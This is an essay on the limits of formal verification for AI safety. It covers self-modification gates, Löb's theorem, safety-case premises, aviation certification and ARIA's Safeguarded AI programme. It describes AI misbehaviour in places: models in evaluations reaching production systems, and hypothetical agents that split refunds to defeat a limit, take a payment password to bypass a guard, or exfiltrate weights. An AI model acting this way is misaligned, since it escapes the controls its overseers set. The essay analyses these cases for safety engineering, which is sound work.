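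The theorem is correct, but it only rules out proofs of the combined statement. It doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that a fixed verifier can't certify every compliant case of high complexity. Whenever a program can calculate whether a case complies, the calculation is a proof, however complex the case. For example, the record of a 40-euro refund might include a random thousand-digit reference number. The verifier may be unable to prove that the record is complex, but it can prove that the refund is within the limit by comparing 40 with 100.

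Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because a fixed checker has to accept those proofs too. If the policy is computable, this theorem does not restrict a designer who rejects unproved actions.

### What refusal costs

Refusing unproved actions means refusing some safe ones, as happened with the tool guards that refuse by default. The share of safe actions refused depends on the rule and the property. Pérez-Acle measured it on small finite models, where exact answers are available. A crude rule that refuses any model containing the forbidden action anywhere admitted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. More careful methods certified as safe 98.2 percent of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. For confidentiality, they certified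 only 42.6 percent of the programs whose status was known.

Programs written to defeat a checker are rare in random samples. An agent that learns what its gatekeeper accepts might produce them more often.

### Updates to the agent itself

An agent may also propose changes to its own code. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate that always stops can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their counterexample is a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The result still holds if the gate makes random choices or its code is hidden. Moser and colleagues also formalised their main theorems in Lean.

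A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The alternative is to test every candidate update under a time limit. This measures the test score reliably, but that may not be the score that matters. Moser and colleagues describe an agent that can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the test. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task to pass but unable to solve another. After five updates, its test score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the original ten tasks.

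*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares proof with statistical classifiers, which guess from an update's features whether it is safe. If safe and unsafe updates look similar, a classifier can lower its risk only by rejecting more safe updates. In one calculation with a million proposed updates and at most one expected mistake in total, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe updates and a verifier about 500,000. The verifier accepts only updates close enough to a version already known to be safe. In a test on GPT-2, it accepted 35 percent of the safe updates, and its guarantee depended on estimates of how strongly the parameters affect behaviour.

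Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. The argument starts from a correct theorem: for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves the program's safety status unchanged. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "safe both before and after the update, or unsafe both before and after".

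Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the update. The paper's example is a counterexample to this. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0. No updated program is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable part was whether the program was safe before the update, which is already known in the case the conclusion covers.

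A small example (not from the paper) shows that the claim about lasting certificates also fails. Suppose each new version runs the old version on the given input and on 0. If the two answers agree, it returns that answer plus one, and otherwise it runs forever. A program that always answers 0 becomes one that always answers 1, then 2, and so on. The behaviour changes with every version, yet a short induction proves that every version answers every input. The same rule turns a program that returns its input into one that runs forever on every input except 0, so the rule meets the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem.

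The paper also argues that an adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. A proof assistant's kernel is a counterexample, since this small program can check proofs about far more complicated programs.

### Löb's theorem

A harder problem arises when the update replaces the checker. Suppose version 1 of an agent reasons in a logic T and accepts a successor only with a proof in T that the successor is safe. Version 2 will also reason in T, and will take any action that T proves safe. To approve version 2 without going through its future actions one by one, version 1 needs to prove, for every action:

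`if T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe`

This looks harmless, but Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself:

`ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)`

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves □ψ → φ. It can verify its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well, and therefore φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
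2. By assumption T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. That is exactly what ψ says, so T proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

Version 1 can therefore establish the condition only for actions that T already proves safe. If it could establish the condition for every statement, that would include false ones such as 0 = 1, and T would then prove 0 = 1. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) describes a program that decides questions in provability logic. When its developers gave it a principle of this kind, the program returned a countermodel instead of a proof.

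The theorem shows only that version 1 can't justify trusting version 2 by this route, not that version 2 is dangerous. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarises a 2013 result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as showing that an agent can trust, in this sense, only successors with a strictly weaker reasoning system. Each successor in a line would then have to reason more weakly than the one before it.

### Reflection in HOL

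*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) discusses an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The easy solution is to keep the replacement mechanism fixed. The system accepts a new version only if it comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and only if the code of the proof checker and the rest of the mechanism is unchanged. Engineers then have to establish only once, from outside the system, that the checker is sound and that what it proves is true. The refund agent could update its language model in this way as long as no update changed the guard.

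To allow changes to the mechanism as well, Fallenstein and Kumar used a formal copy of higher-order logic (HOL) inside HOL4, a proof assistant for that logic. Earlier work had proved that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds a particular model in which the inner statements mean the same as the outer ones. For a given statement φ, the program produces a theorem that if the inner copy proves φ, then φ is true.

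HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so this requires the extra assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual set operations. Set theorists often study this assumption, but the inner proofs can't use it, so the method works only once.

Fallenstein and Kumar therefore used a tower of such cardinals. A system installs version v only if it has a proof that, for every number t, t levels of the tower are enough to guarantee that v and its successors stay safe for t updates. Trusting that proof takes one more level, and installing v is itself one update. So a first system that must stay safe for t + 1 updates needs t + 1 levels, and its guarantee has the same form as the one required of its successors. The construction assumes that the tower has every finite height.

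They implemented these principles in HOL4 but did not build a self-modifying system. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein worked, describes toy agents inside HOL as the next goal. It also reports that the implementation met difficulties that were not obvious from the theory, mostly because of HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types.

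### Other ways round

The proof assistant Milawa takes a more modest approach, which Fallenstein and Kumar describe. Users can replace its whole proof checker if they prove that the new one accepts only statements the old one could prove. The new checker may be much faster, and the replacement requires no new assumptions about the logic. But an agent that changes itself this way can never adopt a stronger logic.

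Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes two logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's argument fails. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* suggests that an agent could believe its logic is sound while holding that belief outside the logic. An objection raised in the discussion of this proposal is that the logic and the belief together form a new system, whose soundness the agent again can't establish.

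Too much trust can also be a problem, because an agent that is satisfied with a proof that some successor will achieve the goal may put the work off forever. According to *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Kumar's approach avoids both this problem and Löb's, but an agent's trust in its own reasoning remains an open question.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with expected utility, because Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They consider an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, and they assume that only outward behaviour affects utility. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same utility as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

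Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision at once and never has to trust a later version. For an agent that decides step by step, they must assume that its separate choices fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain. They offer further assumptions to replace it, but describe all their results as mathematical sketches. The theorems don't depend on whether the objective is good, so an agent with a harmful objective would have just as little reason to change it.

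## Whether a certified core makes the whole system trustworthy

An agent that never changes its own code doesn't run into Löb's theorem. Suppose a company builds a delivery robot of this kind. Its planner and its guard have machine-checked proofs, while its camera network and its learned controller have none. The company argues that the robot is safe because its core is certified. The argument needs five premises:

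1. The code meets its specification.
2. The specification captures what matters.
3. The world stays within the model.
4. The learned components keep their contracts.
5. Every action passes through the certified part.

A proof assistant can settle only the first premise outright. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of an international conference, makes a similar distinction. It defines verification as checking whether developers built the system right, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. Assurance, the broader judgement that a system performs as intended, requires both, and a proof is one form of verification.

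### Evidence for each premise

| Premise | Evidence that can support it | How it could fail in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The code meets its specification | A machine-checked proof, with checks on the trusted base | A bug lets the guard approve a refund above the limit |
| The specification captures what matters | Review by people who know the shop, boundary cases, theorems that link the specification to a simpler one | The limit applies to each refund, so the agent splits a large one in two |
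| The world stays within the model | Measurement, field trials, monitoring | The payment company starts to retry slow payments and pays twice |
| The learned components keep their contracts | Tests on fresh data, partial proofs about the network | The language model records an approval that the customer never gave |
| Every action passes through the certified part | Isolation, security review, attempts to break out | The agent finds the payment password and writes its own program |

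For the first premise, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether the proof is sound, whether the tools are qualified for the job, and whether the verified model matches the system as built. If all three hold, the premise needs no further evidence.

The second premise depends on human judgement. People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state a rule against it. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a shop might not realise that it wants a human to approve large refunds until its agent has paid its first four-figure one. They suggest using prototypes, examples of unacceptable behaviour, and reviewers who look for programs that meet the written requirements but defeat their purpose. Adding AI reviewers may uncover more bugs, but they can all miss the same omission if they all read the same incomplete document.

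Evidence for the third premise has to come from observation, and it can become outdated. Krentsel and colleagues recommend run-time monitors and a staged release. The software runs first on recorded traffic, then on a copy of live traffic where its answers have no effect, and then for a small group of users. A learned world model needs particular care because even a small error in its probabilities can make a planner lose much of its reward.

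The fifth premise is easy to take for granted. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 evaluation runs of Anthropic's Claude models. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but in three runs a misconfigured environment let the models reach the production systems of three organisations. A verified operating system kernel such as seL4 can turn part of this premise into a theorem, but someone still has to check that the agent's computer has no second network connection.

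### One failure in 10,000 hours

The guard's theorem applies only while the camera network's error is at most one metre. Suppose the error exceeds that limit once in 10,000 hours of driving on average. The proof then can't support a claim that the robot has fewer than one collision in 10,000 hours, even if the guard's code is perfect.

More generally, a collision that the theorem rules out can happen only if some premise fails. The collision rate is therefore at most the sum of the rates at which the premises fail. Here are some invented rates for the robot:

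| Cause | Failures per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Bugs in the guard | 2.00 |
| Broken perception contract | 1.00 |
| Brakes weaker than the model assumes | 0.25 |
| Commands that bypass the guard | 0.20 |

The total is 3.45, or one failure in about 2,900 hours. A proof that removes the bugs brings the total down to 1.45, or one failure in 6,900 hours. After that, another proof about the guard would hardly help, while halving the perception failures would bring the rate to one in 10,500 hours. The table has no row for the specification because it doesn't fail at random. If it omits a rule, the omission does harm whenever the situation that rule should cover arises, from the first day on.

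These figures are upper bounds, and the true collision rate may be far lower. If an obstacle is close enough to matter in only one of every thousand contract failures, perception causes a collision once in 10 million hours. But the one-in-a-thousand figure needs its own evidence. Multiplying the two rates without checking whether they are related would be wrong, because a crowded street may both confuse the network and put more obstacles in the way.

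How much testing would establish even the original rate of one in 10,000? If failures occur independently at that rate, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

`e^(−T/10,000)`

For 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, this probability must be at most 0.05, so T must be at least 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30,000 hours. One robot would need 3.4 years of continuous driving, and a hundred robots driving ten hours a day would need a month. If the network fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,400 hours.

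How the testing is done also matters. The testers need an independent measurement of the distance, or they won't notice the failures. The test streets must resemble the streets where the robot will work. And if the company retrains the network afterwards, the 30,000 hours of evidence apply only to the old version.

Regulators use a target of about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing, or some 340,000 years. Nobody can establish such a rate by testing alone, so certification also relies on redundancy, analysis and strict development rules.

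### The case for proving the core anyway

Judging by the record of verified software, a proof removes a whole class of failure. In the invented figures, removing that class more than halves the bound.

A proof also narrows the search for the cause of an accident. If the robot hits a bin, at least one of the proof's premises must have been false. Engineers may find in the robot's log that it slowed by only 3 metres per second every second, instead of the 5 assumed in the model, or that the camera placed the bin two metres too far away. They can then repair that part without also checking the guard's arithmetic or looking for a rare order of events that its logic mishandles.

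I expect a test team would notice the benefit most when planning tests. If the team wants to try ten values each of speed, slope, load, distance and lighting, there are 100,000 combinations. If braking depends only on speed, slope and load, and the distance reading only on distance and lighting, the theorem lets the team test them separately, with 1,000 braking tests and 100 sensor tests. The theorem covers every combination of braking and sensing within the stated limits. The team can also use those limits to decide which conditions to test hardest, such as worn tyres on a wet slope.

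Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how confidence in a proof can strengthen a numerical claim. They considered two channels, one that fails at a known rate and another simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The system fails only if both do, so

`P(system fails) ≤ P(first channel fails) × P(second channel is not perfect)`

Suppose the language model proposes an unapproved refund above the limit in one of 1,000 conversations, and experts put the probability of any relevant fault in the guard at 2 percent. The probability that such a refund goes through is then at most one in 50,000 per conversation. Demonstrating that figure directly would take about 150,000 conversations without a failure, while demonstrating the model's rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

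The 2 percent is a judgement, and it has to include doubts about the specification and the guard's data as well as the code. The experts' doubts about the model and the guard must also be unrelated, or the multiplication is wrong. The method helps much less with the robot's guard. That guard relies on a camera network that will sometimes fail, so the guard has no chance of being perfect.

### How aviation gives credit for proofs

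Aviation regulators have had to decide what a proof can replace. Their main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure could have worse consequences. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how developers can meet some of these objectives with formal methods.

DO-333 attaches conditions to the credit. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the analysis method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it may not. Developers must state and justify their assumptions. To get credit for the compiled program from a proof about source code, they must also show that compilation preserves the proved property. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs under the previous version of the standard.

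A proof doesn't replace all testing, however. Developers still have to run the software on the target computer, which checks parts of the trusted base such as the chip and the memory. They must also justify relying on a proof tool if it replaces a check people would otherwise make. The system's safety requirements come from a separate process, so a proof that the software meets a requirement doesn't count as evidence that the requirement is right. This division closely matches the five premises.

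Neural networks fit badly into DO-178C, which expects developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. No one can do this for an individual weight in a pedestrian detector. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They also have to provide evidence of how the model performs on new data and how stable its answers are, and reduce whatever risk remains.

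EASA's guidance treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence, especially for stability. A proof about a network can therefore count as evidence for a particular objective, but the applicant still needs evidence for the others. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace studied the use of formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component. Collins contributed the same kind of network to the verification competition. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

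### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proofs to cover far more than a guard. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people can keep control of very capable AI only by building systems that provably meet human requirements. AI would find the proofs, and people would need to trust only a simple checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The AI's output is used only after the verifier has shown that, according to the world model, it meets the specification. This design resembles the guards in cars, but its world model is far more ambitious.

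Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees cover simplified descriptions of the world, not the world itself. Engineers had a guarantee that the Mars rover Perseverance's onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also argued that a proof about the world would need detailed data on its present state.

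*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model must be sound but need not be exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A model can therefore leave many things open, including much of the initial state, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. A robust planner uses the same idea when it plans for the worst model in a set. If observations depart from the model, a monitor switches the system to a more cautious policy. Developers can also verify a system for only a short period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again.

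Dickson described supporters as promising failure rates of 0 percent. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification may refer to probabilities, so the guarantee can be a limit on the risk. For example, a proof might show that, given the model, a part has at most a 1 percent chance of overheating.

These replies address the charge that a guarantee has to be exact or absolute, but they don't explain how anyone would know that a model allows for everything that might happen. In the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The objection to monitoring seems wrong to me, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. Whether useful models are feasible depends on the subject. Engineers can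 measure how badly a set of brakes might perform, but another commenter asks what a sound model of human psychology would look like, and I don't know of a good answer. A model that allowed any reaction to any sentence would be sound, but a verifier that used it couldn't approve any sentence.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises two further problems in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. The second is that reality is partly unknown. Having the verifier check each output, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, largely removes the first problem but not the second.

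Omohundro gave Dickson the usual answer to Rice's theorem, that engineers can choose to build systems whose safety is provable, and added that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. Another participant doubted that this helps much, because scientists need observations to choose their approximations even when predicting how water freezes under pressure.

I find another commenter's objection the most convincing. Suppose a program sends only ordinary requests, but one sequence of them triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Proving that the program does no harm would require a description of every system it might affect, including bugs that nobody has found. Proving that the program resists attack is much easier, because the proof has to describe only the program and its inputs.

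Omohundro then described the narrower aim of making software, cryptography and hardware secure against attacks by AI. This is far more plausible, since the owners of a system can say what they want to protect. But it also covers less because, as one respondent pointed out, a hostile AI might act outside the protected infrastructure.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby reach a similar position from safety engineering in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). In their tradition, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they recommend trusting the learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with several layers of simpler guards. They acknowledge that this is difficult when a guard itself needs machine learning, as a self-driving car's guard usually does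 to locate other vehicles.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's remedies is diversity. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner, each with its own network, both miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. But if a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner, such as thick fog, both miss about one in 10,000. The second sensor then makes the miss rate in the contract ten times lower, compared with a thousand times lower if the misses were independent. Their position seems to fit the evidence best of those in this debate, because it uses proofs without relying on them to make up for poor perception.

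### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the more ambitious idea with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. David Dalrymple led it at first. The plan was to let AI control things like energy networks from behind a "gatekeeper" that gives quantitative safety guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should always work this way.

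ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, adds in the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

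None of these reasons involves a technical failure of gatekeepers. ARIA stopped before the large demonstrations that might have shown whether they work, so the change is weak evidence about the technology. It is stronger evidence about adoption, and should lower hopes that AI companies will hold back their models until gatekeepers are ready.

The programme now concentrates on tools for AI-written proofs and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that attacks made purely by sending data are a bounded problem. If engineers can specify what a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no unintended behaviour to exploit. The gap between the model and reality is smaller here than on a street. But the argument does not cover phishing, misconfiguration, tampering with suppliers or physical side channels, and ARIA estimates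 that purely digital attacks account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

ARIA also warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may omit real attacks, and that the trusted base may fail in use. It therefore plans to fund three to six teams that build verified components, and an independent team that attacks them. In each eight-week cycle, the builders get six weeks to build and prove a component, the attackers get one week to break it, and everyone spends the last week on the lessons. The attackers can see all of the builders' work.

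This design could produce evidence that the debate lacks about how often a determined attacker gets past a proof and which premise the attack exploits. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, but as of mid-November ARIA had not named the teams. For now the programme's output is mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates, some of it finished. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with companies to test uses of AI in them.

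Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects specifications to need more attention as proofs become easier to produce, so part of the funding goes to tools that help people examine specifications. Ammann also says that buyers and regulators need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in front of them, since a certificate for last month's guard does not cover this month's.

### What a security agenda asks for

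In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which AI security work matters most. Formal verification of security properties came ninth among the ten most important areas, behind rules for what agents may access (third) and methods for auditing AI companies and their systems (seventh). The ranking summarizes opinions, and some of the people who wrote the report have a commercial interest in its advice. One of them co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and the report discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could help that business.

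One goal of the agenda is to build provable mechanisms against specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without permission. This is a sensible target because engineers can often prove a limit on something countable instead of having to define the dangerous action. For example, they could prove that a gateway never lets more than 10 gigabytes a day leave a data centre. Stealing a model with a terabyte of weights through that gateway would then take at least 100 days, whatever the model or an attacker tried. The security team would still have to make sure that no other cable leaves the building and that someone checks the traffic within those 100 days.
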